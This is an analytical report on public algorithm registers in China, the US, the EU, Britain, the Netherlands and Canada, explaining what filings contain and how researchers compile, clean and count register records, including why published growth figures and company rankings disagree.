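# Public algorithm registers as evidence about deployed AI systems and their safeguards

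## What algorithm registers are and what a filing contains

An algorithm register is a published list of algorithms or AI systems that a public authority keeps, or requires others to keep. Most registers cover software that government offices use in dealing with the public, such as a model that scores benefit claims, a chatbot on a ministry's website or a program that matches passport photographs. China's register covers companies' products, from the recommendation feeds of video apps to nearly every chatbot on the Chinese market. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had mapped 69 active repositories worldwide by 2024. These lists go by different names (registry, inventory, repository) and differ in nearly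 every other respect.

Scholars of the European registers tend to limit the definition to the public sector. Peljto and colleagues quote one such wording, "a log of algorithmic decision making systems used by a public authority", which would exclude China's register. A broader definition, any published list that an authority keeps or requires, covers both the European registers and China's.

A filing is what a company or public body submits to the authority, and the organisation that submits it is the filer. A record is one published entry. It may be much shorter than the filing, because an authority can collect a long technical file and publish only a few lines of it. A declared safeguard is a protection that the filer says exists, such as a test before launch, a human check on each decision or a route of appeal. If a British department writes in its record that a caseworker reviews every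 score, that is the department's own account and does not establish that caseworkers do so.

Five national registers supply most of the data researchers use. China appears twice in the table because it runs two filing procedures.

| Register | Who files | Compulsory? | Review before deployment? | Main published fields | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, algorithm filing | Companies with public-facing algorithmic services | Yes | Procedural check, online | Algorithm name and category, company, product, main purpose, filing number | Word documents, in batches |
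| China, generative AI service filing | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Yes | Yes, with consultation and testing by the local regulator | Model name, company, location, date | Lists on the regulator's website |
| US federal inventory | Federal agencies, apart from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies | Yes, every year | No outside approval | Use, purpose, stage, vendor, high-impact status, risk practices | Spreadsheets |
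| Netherlands | Public bodies, national and local | No | No | General information, responsible use, functioning, metadata | Searchable website |
| United Kingdom | Central departments, and agencies that serve the public | Yes, without penalties | No | Purpose, owner, supplier, human review, appeals, data, risks, impact assessments | Searchable website |
| Canada | Federal institutions, through the Treasury Board Secretariat | No separate filing duty in the first version | No | System, institution, purpose, users, developer, status, data sources | Downloadable dataset |

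The American inventory began with an executive order of December 2020, and Congress made it a statutory requirement in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the questions. Its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 introduced the label "high-impact" for a use whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum practices for those uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and a route of appeal, and they report in the inventory whether they do. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive a practice. OMB gathers the answers but does not license individual uses. Each record describes a use, so one commercial product can appear in many agencies' inventories.

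The Dutch register opened in December 2022 and is voluntary. Organisations affiliate first and may publish later or not at all. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 affiliated organisations and 1,450 published descriptions on 5 June 2026. A national publication standard arranges each record under four headings: general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. Under responsible use, the filer describes the purpose, legal basis, human intervention and risk management in its own words. The record has no field for training data. Peljto and colleagues point out that the closest is a free-text field called "Gegevens" (data), which does not separate training data from the data a system processes day to day.

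That gap is a structural omission. The form has no field for the information, so its absence is not evidence about the filer. If the form has a field and a municipality leaves it blank, the gap is a reporting omission, for which the municipality is responsible. Anyone compiling statistics from the records has to separate the two kinds of omission to avoid blaming filers for gaps caused by the form.

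Canada's federal register came last. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for the Canadian government, launched it in November 2025 and compiled the first version largely from information that institutions had already disclosed elsewhere. Federal institutions have a stricter duty under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. They must complete and publish an impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into production. Researchers studying Canadian safeguards need both the register and these assessments, because the register's fields mostly cover what a system does and who built it.

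### China's two tracks

The Chinese regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. The idea of an algorithm register appeared in 2021 in non-binding Guiding Opinions. The first binding duty came with the Provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in effect since 1 March 2022. They cover services that rank, select or push content to users, such as news feeds and search results, and dispatch systems that assign orders to delivery riders. Under Article 24, a provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". The regulations define neither phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the Chinese and British systems using official documents and published records, finds that in practice the duty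 reaches all public-facing AI services.

China next extended the filing requirement to deep synthesis, its legal term for media that AI generates or alters, such as images, video and voices. Under Article 19 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which took effect on 10 January 2023, providers file through the same online system that recommendation services already used. The form now has seven categories of algorithm. Five cover recommendation, search, content filtering, ranking and scheduling. The other two are for generative AI, one for companies that serve end users directly and one for companies that supply the technology to business clients.

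The Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers whose services meet the same public-opinion test to complete a security assessment and a filing. This led to a separate procedure, which Pi and colleagues call large-model filing. Algorithm filing covers a service and its effects on its users, while large-model filing covers the underlying model, including its training data and the measures that control its output. A company with a public chatbot may need both.

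The procedures also differ. The CAC handles algorithm filings online, with a manual, a portal and a procedural check. For a generative AI service, the company goes through several rounds of consultation and testing with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues note that this offline part of the process has no explicit legal basis.

China distinguishes *bei'an* (备案), or filing, from *dengji* (登记), or registration, a lighter procedure that serves record-keeping and involves no substantive approval beforehand. A filing requires a security self-assessment and a public statement of how the algorithm works, and it results in an official number. Under the CAC's notices on generative AI, registration applies to apps and functions that call an already filed model through a programming interface. For example, a bank that uses another company's filed model in its customer chat would register, while the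 model's developer would have filed. Pi and colleagues call both procedures Beian because they overlap. That suits a comparison of regulatory systems, but it blurs a distinction that matters for judging how closely officials looked at a given product.

Pi and colleagues describe the whole system as approval before market entry, and the sanctions support that description. A company that has not filed may be unable to launch, or may face forced withdrawal of its service, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability. Some app stores have removed apps without a filing and now ask for the filing number with every new listing. But the legal text is looser than the practice, since Article 24 of the recommendation rules lets a provider file within ten working days after its service starts. "Approval before launch" therefore fits generative AI, where officials test the model, better than recommendation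 feeds, where the check is procedural and some of the pressure to file comes from app stores.

Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm, and several other local governments have similar schemes. These subsidies may give a company reason to file early or to file an algorithm it barely uses, so a record is not quite proof that a product has users.

#### What companies submit

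An algorithm filing has three parts. The part on the company contains its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm, a signed letter of commitment and the licence that every Chinese website needs. The part on the algorithm describes its data sources, model architecture, logic and measures against risk, and includes a security self-assessment on a template specific to the algorithm's category. The part on the product links the algorithm to a real service. It states how users reach the function, on which platforms, how many use it each month, whether they can switch off personalisation and what protections exist for minors.

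Much of this information comes from screenshots in the portal's downloadable user manual, which Sheehan and Du (2022) examined in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*. On one page, the provider must name every open-source and self-built dataset that trained the model, give the source of each, and state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. On another, the provider uploads the self-assessment as a PDF. Sheehan and Du concluded that the rules apparently did not give the state direct access to algorithms or their code, although some observers had believed they did.

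For a generative AI service, the company also submits the model's service agreement, the rules its data annotators follow, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A national safety standard that took effect in 2025 is the practical benchmark for the filing.

#### What the CAC publishes

The public sees very little of this. For the algorithm track, the CAC publishes the algorithm's name, category, company, product, main purpose and filing number, along with a short plain-language statement that the company writes itself. It releases these entries in batches of Word documents on its website, with no way to search or filter them, so researchers have to download the files and build their own database. The list of generative AI services gives only the model, the company, the location and the date the filing went through.

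The plain-language statements add little. Sheehan and Du looked at the first thirty, which the CAC released in August 2022 and which included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most were a single page with six short answers. The social network Weibo described its list of trending searches as a sum of "search popularity, discussion popularity, and dissemination popularity", multiplied by an interaction coefficient. Sheehan and Du concluded that an outsider who had never seen the algorithm could have guessed as much. The CAC holds a longer version of each filing, so a brief public statement does not prove that the full filing lacks detail, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was prepared carefully.

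#### A specimen: DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose language model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, first appeared in the register in the batch that the CAC published in June 2024. By November 2025, it had two of the register's 5,822 entries, and Tencent had 33.

The June 2024 entry lists DeepSeek's legal name, the algorithm's category (one of seven), the product that uses it, its stated purpose, and the filing number issued by the CAC. The date of the batch shows that DeepSeek had completed a Chinese regulatory filing seven months before the model that made it famous. Analysts who followed the lists could have seen the name, but they could hardly have known that it mattered, because the entry looks like thousands of others from little-known companies, and a count of filings would have put DeepSeek near the bottom of the industry.

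The entry omits nearly everything an engineer or a safety researcher would ask about, including the model's size, its training data, any test results, the list of blocked words and any description of safeguards. The procedure requires a self-assessment, so DeepSeek must have submitted one. A reader can infer from this that the company declared some protections, but not which ones.

The entry also dates from June 2024, so it cannot describe the model DeepSeek released in January 2025. Companies must report changes to their filings within ten working days, but the CAC does not update the Word files already on its website. Connecting the entry to the DeepSeek that people use today requires assuming a continuity that the published fields do not establish.

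### The EU database for high-risk AI systems

The European Union is building a register that will cover both companies and public bodies. Its AI Act of 2024 classes certain uses of AI as high-risk; the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as exam scoring, CV-sorting software, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must enter itself and the system in an EU database, and public authorities that deploy one must register as well. The public part should be free, searchable and machine-readable, which would make it far easier to work with than the CAC's Word files.

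The database will be slow to fill. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Only one of the awaited standards had come out as of October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

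The postponement names Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but not Section 5, which contains the duty to register (Article 49). Read alone, Article 49 has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 and have been postponed, so the most natural reading is that providers have nothing they must register until those rules apply. Systems already on the market before the new dates may stay unregistered for longer, because the rules cover them only if their design changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes.

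A provider's entry will contain its name and contact details, the system's intended purpose, a concise description of its data and operating logic, its market status, any certificate from an outside assessor, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. A public authority adds summaries of its fundamental-rights and data-protection impact assessments, which are the closest thing in the database to a statement of the authority's own safeguards.

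The Act also requires an entry from providers who conclude that their system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, even though its use is listed in Annex III. The 2026 amendment kept this duty but removed two fields from the form, the short summary of the provider's grounds and the list of member states where the system is on offer. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public will see which exemption a provider claims without seeing the reasoning. This is a loss because in these cases a company has judged its own system harmless.

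Police, migration, asylum and border-control systems go into a secure section that the public cannot see. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database says that only specific national authorities will have access to systems in these areas; Article 49(4) of the Act adds the Commission. The entries are also shorter, because providers do not supply instructions for use and the authorities that deploy the systems do not enter summaries of their impact assessments. *Annex II*, published by the European civil liberties group Statewatch, reprints the list of fields as it stood before the amendment and marks those that do not apply to policing and migration. Certain critical-infrastructure systems, for instance in water or electricity supply, go into national databases instead.

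The definition of AI further limits which systems the European register covers. Peljto and colleagues observe that the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude linear and logistic regression from that definition. A simple statistical score that a benefits office uses to rank claimants could therefore appear in a national register but not in the European one.

### Britain's published records and China's gate

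The British register defines its scope broadly. It uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common template that began as a voluntary pilot in November 2021 and became compulsory for central government on 6 February 2024. The requirement has no statutory basis. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, all government departments must file, as must arm's-length bodies (public agencies that run at some distance from ministers) that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. The standard is recommended for the rest of the public sector.

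Whether a tool needs a record depends on how officials use it. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires one if the tool significantly influences a decision with public effect or interacts directly with the public. A department that uses text-recognition software to digitise paper application forms must file a record, because people whose handwriting the software reads poorly could lose access to a service. An archive that uses the same software to digitise old letters does not have to file one, nor does a department whose civil servants use Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings. The duty starts at the pilot stage, and a department should update the record when it retires the tool. Officials may withhold anything that freedom-of-information law would let them withhold, though under the policy they should try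 making a sensitive answer more general before removing it.

A record in the British register has two tiers. Tier 1 briefly gives the tool's name, what it is, why the organisation uses it and whom to contact. Tier 2 is longer and covers the responsible official, the supplier, the type of procurement and the alternatives the department considered. It explains how the tool fits into a decision, how people review its output and how someone can appeal. It also covers the model's architecture and performance, the data for development and operation, and the risks, mitigations and impact assessments. Only Tier 1 was public during the pilot, but both tiers are now public by default. Pi and colleagues found no stated reason for the change. Publishing Tier 2 made the British register usable as evidence about safeguards, unlike the Chinese lists.

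A senior official in each organisation answers for the accuracy of its records, and there is no further check. A department that fails to file can still deploy the tool. Pi and colleagues describe a record that the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces published in 2022 for a tool that would help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. The record was detailed enough to list 46 risk factors, but it lacked an impact assessment, which the forces promised to supply before deployment. As of 2025 nobody had added the assessment or changed the entry, and readers could learn only from other sources that the project was on hold. In 2022 a House of Lords committee had already argued that a register needs regular review and some form of penalty to stay accurate.

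Pi and colleagues identify three functions of registers in their comparison. A register can show the shape of a whole industry or public sector even when individual records are poor, as the Chinese lists do. It can give a regulator control, provided that filing is compulsory, someone verifies it and failure has consequences. It can also serve as a base for later rules: China added deep synthesis, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content to a system it had built for recommendation feeds, while the scope of the British standard has changed little since it became compulsory. Pi and colleagues compare the designs on paper and deliberately do not judge whether either register works. They could not observe how Chinese officials verify a technical file or whether the officials have the staff to do it. Sheehan and Du mention a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to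 use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. A single meeting in the register's early days is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to read too much into a filing number.

The Chinese and British registers differ in design, and anyone using their records as evidence needs to account for this first. In China, companies must file to get market access, and the regulator keeps most of each filing private. A published record is therefore a sign that a company passed some official check, but it gives almost no indication of what the company promised in order to pass. In Britain, a department writes its own account, which nobody reviews, and all of it goes online except what officials withhold. Readers can see what the department promised, but they have only its word for it.

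## How filings are turned into a dataset

Researchers can rarely analyse register filings as published. They first have to collect the files, translate them and match up fields that differ between countries. They then have to decide which records describe the same system, which filers belong to the same company and which sector each product serves. Two careful researchers can make these decisions differently and get different totals from the same filings.

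For *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) assembled 8,368 records about AI in 72 countries and compared the registers on 23 common fields.

### Collecting the files

Das and Guha searched for each country's name together with terms such as "AI register" between 26 June and 11 July 2026. They accepted sources that were public, listed identifiable systems and covered one or more whole countries. They found 17 national sources but excluded three, because Australia's library requires a membership and they found only lookup pages, with no downloadable data, for China and India. They then added two international collections: Public Sector Tech Watch, which covers Europe, and a combined inventory from the Policy Innovation Lab and the US Agency for International Development. That makes 16 registers, which matches their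 count of 120 pairwise comparisons (16 × 15 ÷ 2), although they give the number as 17 in their introduction.

The American data come as one consolidated table. Das and Guha had to convert web pages and feeds into tables for Argentina, Brazil and Norway. Researchers have to compile China's algorithm filings from the CAC's Word files. The CAC's separate lists of generative AI services include both filed services and registered applications that run on someone else's filed model. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 newly filed services and 46 newly registered applications for January and February 2026. A total of 94 would count the applications as if they were models.

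A dataset's contents also depend on when the files were downloaded. The US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) offers a 2025 spreadsheet that the agency first released on 10 February 2026 and last replaced on 4 May, alongside a plain-text version dated 7 April. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, several other agencies added detail to their files around an April compliance deadline, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. A study of safeguards that used the February files could therefore reach different results from one that used the May files, though both would cite "the 2025 inventory".

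China appears to be missing from Das and Guha's data because of a mistake. Their footnote for the Chinese register links to a Ministry of Industry and Information Technology page for looking up website licences. Huawei Cloud's *网站备案 常见问题* (2022), a help document on website filing, sends customers to the same address to check a site's number. UCloud's *Changes to the MIIT Filing System Domain Notification*, a notice from another cloud provider, identifies the site as the ministry's system for websites, IP addresses and domains. The CAC runs the algorithm portal at a different address. Website filing and algorithm filing are both called *bei'an*, which probably caused the confusion. Das and Guha also cite the paper by Pi and colleagues, which gives the correct portal and describes the Word files.

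Adding the 5,822 Chinese entries that Pi and colleagues counted in November 2025 would have made the dataset about 70% larger. A better reason to leave them out is that China's register lists companies' products, while Das and Guha study AI in government. Their exclusion is not evidence that China releases no data.

### Translation and common fields

Das and Guha used OpenAI's GPT-5 to translate documents into English, and they report no check of the translations' accuracy. Translation errors can affect the later search for matching records, which compares the wording of descriptions. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of Chinese generative AI filings up to April 2025 by the consultancy Trivium China, comes with a spreadsheet that shows the original Chinese next to the machine translation. Having the original text helps most with names. The company that Pi and colleagues call Xiaobing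 appears in Trivium's report as Xiaoice, so a program that compared only the English spellings would count it as two companies.

Next, each register's fields are mapped to shared concepts. Das and Guha settled on 23, including the responsible organisation, the system's stage of development, its legal basis, human involvement and contact details. They grouped fields on "human review required", "human intervention" and "human involved in the final decision" under human involvement. This makes the registers comparable, but the fields differ slightly in meaning, since an office might require staff to review a sample of outputs and still let the software decide each case. Das and Guha kept the original wording in their data, so readers interested in safeguards can check it, and they left missing values blank.

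They kept structural omissions apart from reporting omissions, and for every field that a register does contain they calculated:

completion rate = records with a reported value ÷ eligible records

A register's average completion rate covers only the fields on its form. This is fair to filers but favors short forms, so the rate is hard to interpret without the number of fields. The US inventory covers 21 of the 23 concepts and averages 54.9% completion, while Argentina's register covers five and reaches 100%. If every field applied to every record, an average US record would contain about 11.5 answers (0.549 × 21), compared with five in an Argentine one.

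The formula's result also depends on what counts as "eligible". Many of the American questions, such as the one on impact assessments, apply only to high-impact uses, so leaving them blank in a low-impact record is not a failure to report. Das and Guha do not explain how they treated these conditional questions, so their 54.9% may make the agencies' reporting look worse than it was.

Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem more thoroughly in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, which covers only the US files. They read each year's instructions and marked every question in every record as required, not required, optional or unspecified. They then sorted the answers into six states: present, an explicit no, not applicable, blank, unknown and withheld. A crude count of missing safeguards would treat an agency that answers "no" to a question about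 operator training the same as one that leaves the cell empty, although only the first has disclosed something. They could compare requirements only between 2024 and 2025, because the 2023 release came without a guide to which questions were required.

### Measuring overlap and concentration

Das and Guha used the Jaccard index to compare both forms and lists. If one set has *a* members, another has *b*, and they share *c*, then

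J = c ÷ (a + b − c)

The Jaccard index (J) divides the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items across both, so it is 0 when they share nothing and 1 when they are identical. Two forms with eight and ten fields, six of them shared, score 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. Norway's register has 179 records and the European collection has 65 Norwegian ones. They share 48, so J = 48 ÷ 196 ≈ 0.245. This looks low partly because the lists differ in size. Even if all 65 European records had appeared in the Norwegian register, the index could not have exceeded 65 ÷ 179, or about 0.36. Das and Guha therefore also report what share of each list they found in the other.

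For concentration, they used the normalised Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. With N organisations, each holding a share *s* of the records:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

H\* = (H − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)

H alone cannot fall below 1/N, so the normalisation stretches the scale to run from 0, when all organisations have equal shares, to 1, when one of them has everything. Take an invented register with 20 records from four filers:

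| Filer | Records | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| D | 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 20 | 1.0 | H = 0.36 |

With four companies (N = 4), the normalised index is H\* = (0.36 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.15. If C and D turn out to belong to the same company, the raw index H rises to 0.38, but N drops to 3 and H\* falls to 0.07. If C instead turns out to be a subsidiary of A, H\* rises to 0.19. Cleaning up company names can therefore move the normalised index in either direction, so a study that reports it should also give the raw index or the largest filers' shares.

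Das and Guha do give such shares, but their American figures don't match a count published elsewhere. They report an H\* of 0.05, with NASA as the largest organisation at 14.6% of records and the top five at 58.2%. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* lists 3,611 uses, including 447 at the Department of Health and Human Services and 425 at NASA. That puts NASA second with 11.8%, and the top five agencies at 52.4%. Some records may have been left out of Das and Guha's calculation. Das and colleagues found that 704 records in the 2025 file had no identifier, and 425 is 14.6% of the remaining 2,907. Das and Guha built their record labels partly from the original identifiers, so the match may not be a coincidence, but their paper doesn't confirm this.

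### Duplicates, company names and sectors

The same system can appear in a national register and in an international collection. Das and Guha kept such duplicates, labelled each record with its source, and then looked for matching pairs in the eight cases where a national and an international list covered the same country. A program proposed 490 pairs by comparing titles, organisations, web addresses, dates and the meaning of descriptions. Das and Guha checked these by hand and accepted 81.

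Five out of six suggested matches failed the strict check, so a similarity score is weak evidence of a match when hundreds of offices have a chatbot with a similar description. The 81 matches that passed are trustworthy, but the check does not show how many true matches the program missed. Das and Guha acknowledge that they had no complete list to measure this against. A researcher could estimate the number by drawing a random sample of unmatched records and searching for a match to each by hand. Without that estimate, an unmatched record may still have a true match, and every overlap figure in the study is a minimum.

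China's regulator lists deep synthesis algorithms and generative AI services separately, so one chatbot can have a record in both lists. Trivium added the 3,234 algorithm records to the 505 service records and got 3,739, but warned that a few were probably duplicates. If all 505 services also had an algorithm record, the true number of products would be 3,234, so duplicates account for at most 505 records, or 13.5% of the total.

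Entity resolution, or working out which filers belong to the same company, is harder because the register often doesn't contain the evidence. Trivium's list contained 2,353 different company names, but one technology group may file through several subsidiaries, so Trivium rounded this down to an estimate of about 2,000 companies. For the best-known groups, it added a column that links each filer to its parent. Manual work of this kind produces errors. Trivium gives a total of 75 records for the three state telecoms companies, but its separate figures for them (41, 38 and 6) add up to 85. Trivium calls its findings preliminary and asks readers to send corrections.

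Most registers do not sort their records by industry in a way that suits researchers, so language models now do much of the sorting. Trivium asked DeepSeek's model to assign one sector to each of 3,739 records, then reviewed 500 of the assignments. It judged that the model had done "fairly well" but published no error rate. A random sample of 500 is large enough to give a useful estimate. If 90% of the assignments were right, the margin of error would be under three percentage points. But a sample of that size is too small to test the rarer sectors. DeepSeek placed ten products under "pets", and a random 500 would contain one or two of them. Allowing only one sector per record also forces arbitrary choices, since a program that generates medical images has to count as either health or multimedia.

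In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) coded the American inventory with fixed rules, which was possible because it has many structured fields. For the longer British descriptions, Castellacci had Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, apply rules set before the coding began. Setting rules in advance prevents a researcher from adjusting the categories after seeing the results, but it cannot supply facts missing from the records. For example, Castellacci's typology partly classifies uses by whether they are new to their market, which depends on what other organisations were doing at the time.

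### Linking records across years

A researcher can calculate growth from two totals, but checking whether agencies changed their account of a system requires matching its entries across successive files. This is difficult with the American files because OMB's 2024 table had no identifier column, the 2023 and 2025 identifiers follow different formats, and agencies rename their systems.

Das and colleagues began with 710 records for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. They linked records by exact rules, applied in order: the same identifier, the same title, the same title in a different bureau, and a title that began with the whole of another. The last rule linked records of the National Archives' search tool, which gained the nickname "ArchiAI" in 2025. For the remaining records, they scored every possible pair on title, description and bureau. They then used the Hungarian algorithm,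 a standard method for pairing two lists to maximize the total score, to find the best match for each record. The first author reviewed the high-scoring pairs and marked each as accepted, rejected or uncertain.

The matching rules produced 1,332 links between 2024 and 2025, covering 62% of the 2024 records. Only 150 uses could be followed through all three years. Das and colleagues do not call the rest new or discontinued, because an agency may have merged, split or moved a use in ways the rules could not detect.

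Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) used a simpler method, matching on agency and name, and linked more than 1,000 uses. Comparing its results with those of Das and colleagues, who linked more uses, gives a rough test of how much the elaborate procedure matters. Among uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, Brookings found that 32 of 207 (15%) had lost the equivalent label in 2025, while Das and colleagues found 44 of 272 (16%). The simpler method was good enough for this question, at least for the uses that either team could trace.

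### Did American AI use grow by 105% or 69%?

Government Executive reported that the number of federal AI uses grew by 105% in 2025. Brookings put the growth at 69%, and FedScoop at nearly 70%. All three used a 2025 total of about 3,600 and differed only in their totals for 2024.

OMB published the 2024 table before it was complete. An archived copy of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) from 17 December 2024 lists 1,757 uses from 37 agencies and states that OMB would process updates on a rolling basis. FedScoop noted at the time that the Justice, Transportation and Education departments were still missing. By 23 January 2025, OMB listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The increase of 376 equals the combined entries of four late additions: Justice with 240, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16. The Department of Justice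 counts 241 entries, so an agency's own file can differ slightly from the consolidated table.

The two calculations are therefore:

3,611 ÷ 1,757 = 2.06, growth of about 105%

3,611 ÷ 2,133 = 1.69, growth of about 69%

The lower figure is correct because the higher one includes the Justice Department's AI in 2025 but not in 2024. The mistake has persisted. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives the correct baseline of 2,133 but still describes 3,611 as more than double.

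A researcher who relied on the December table would make a larger error on risk. That table contained 227 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety, while the complete January table contained 351. All 124 additional uses belonged to Justice. The 445 high-impact uses in 2025 are a 96% increase over the December count and a 27% increase over the January count. Neither percentage accounts for the change in definition.

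Even the 69% growth figure combines new uses with existing uses reported for the first time. NASA went from 18 records to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun including research uses it had left out before. With NASA excluded from both years, the growth is 51%.

### Why Alibaba leads one ranking and is missing from another

In Trivium's ranking, Alibaba leads with 66 records, including those of its financial affiliate Ant, and Tencent follows with 52. In Pi and colleagues' ranking, Tencent leads with 33, followed by ByteDance (23), Baidu (19), SenseTime (16) and Xiaobing (14). Alibaba is not in the top five. The two studies differ in their dates, the types of record they include and how they define a company.

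The different end dates cannot explain why Pi and colleagues have lower totals than Trivium for Tencent and Baidu. Trivium's data end in April 2025 and Pi and colleagues' in November, after many more batches had come out. The CAC leaves its old files online unchanged, so a company's total should not fall over time. ByteDance's rises from 20 to 23, but Tencent's falls by 19 and Baidu's by 5.

Differences in record type explain a little of the disagreement between the two studies. Trivium included the separate list of generative AI services and left out recommendation and search algorithms. Pi and colleagues sort their entries into the seven categories of the algorithm track, which suggests that they did not include the generative AI services. The totals support this. About 87% of their 5,822 entries, or some 5,080, are generative algorithms, and Trivium's 3,234 would have grown to roughly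 that number in seven months at the pace of 250 to 300 a month that it observed. The missing list might explain why DeepSeek has three records in one study and two in the other, but it is too short to explain the difference in Alibaba's ranking. Alibaba has 66 records in Trivium's data and would have had to lose at least 52 of them, more than a tenth of all the generative AI services on the list, to rank below the fifth place in Pi and colleagues' data, which has 14. Five of the six Alibaba records that Trivium prints as examples also carry the long numeric codes of the algorithm track, which suggests that they did not come from the missing list.

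The remaining explanation is the grouping of subsidiaries, which fits the numbers well. Trivium's six examples come from five Alibaba businesses: the logistics company Cainiao, the shopping site Tmall, the research institute DAMO Academy, the office app DingTalk and the food-delivery service Ele.me. If 66 records were divided among five filers, each could have 14 or fewer. Pi and colleagues also seem to have counted filers by name, since their 1.54 records per entity is closer to the 1.59 in Trivium's data before grouping than to the nearly 1.9 after it. Tencent's count falls less under this method, presumably because it files more of its products under one name.

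The more useful ranking depends on the question. A study of market power should group companies by ownership, with a stated rule for affiliates such as Ant, which Alibaba does not fully own. A study of who must answer to the regulator should count each legal filer separately. Trivium's spreadsheet is public and includes the filers' names, so anyone could test the explanation by recounting its April records without the grouping.

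## How many systems the registers list, and what the counts measure

Register totals are hard to compare between countries because each country counts a different thing as one record, and the latest totals are up to a year apart. Regrouping company names can reorder a ranking, but it doesn't change the total number of records.

| Register | Records | Date | What one record stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
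| China, algorithm filing | 5,822 | November 2025 | An algorithm in a company's product |
| China, generative AI services filed | 1,245 | 31 October 2026 | A service that passed the regulator's tests |
| China, generative AI applications registered | 955 | 31 October 2026 | An app or function that calls a filed model |
| US federal inventory | 3,611 | 2025 inventory | One agency's use of a system |
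| Netherlands | 1,507 | Mid-2026 | An algorithm that a public body describes |
| Canada | 409 | November 2025 | A system in a federal institution |
| United Kingdom | 133 | Mid-2026 | An algorithmic tool in a public body |

The column adds up to 13,682, but the sum is not meaningful because it mixes models, apps, tools and agencies' uses of tools. Das and Guha, whose data include the Dutch and British totals, ask readers not to treat registers as censuses. Even a single register can mix different kinds of system. Pi and colleagues found that about 10% of the British records describe rule-based classifiers, which sort cases by fixed rules and many people would not call AI.

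### China's totals

Two Chinese totals from November 2025 are similar but seem to cover different sets of systems, so one does not confirm the other. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 registered algorithms. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, counted more than 6,000 records, omitting recommendation and search algorithms but including the generative AI services that Pi and colleagues seem to have left out.

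Adding the generative records on both lists reconciles the two counts. About 5,080 of Pi and colleagues' entries are generative algorithms. The regulatory news service MLex, in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), counts 748 filed services and 435 registered applications on the other list at the end of 2025. The total is about 6,260 records. Trivium China used the same scope as Qian when it counted 3,739 generative tools in April 2025, so the number of generative records grew by at least 60% in seven months.

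The figure of 5,822 is now well out of date. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024) shows five more batches of generative algorithms between January and October 2026. If companies kept filing at the 250 to 300 a month that Trivium observed in early 2025, the algorithm list now has around 9,000 entries, though that is an extrapolation. The total also rises in steps because the CAC releases filings in batches, six to eighteen weeks apart. The August 2024 batch contained 487 algorithms, according to the South China Morning Post, so two researchers who count a week apart can differ by hundreds.

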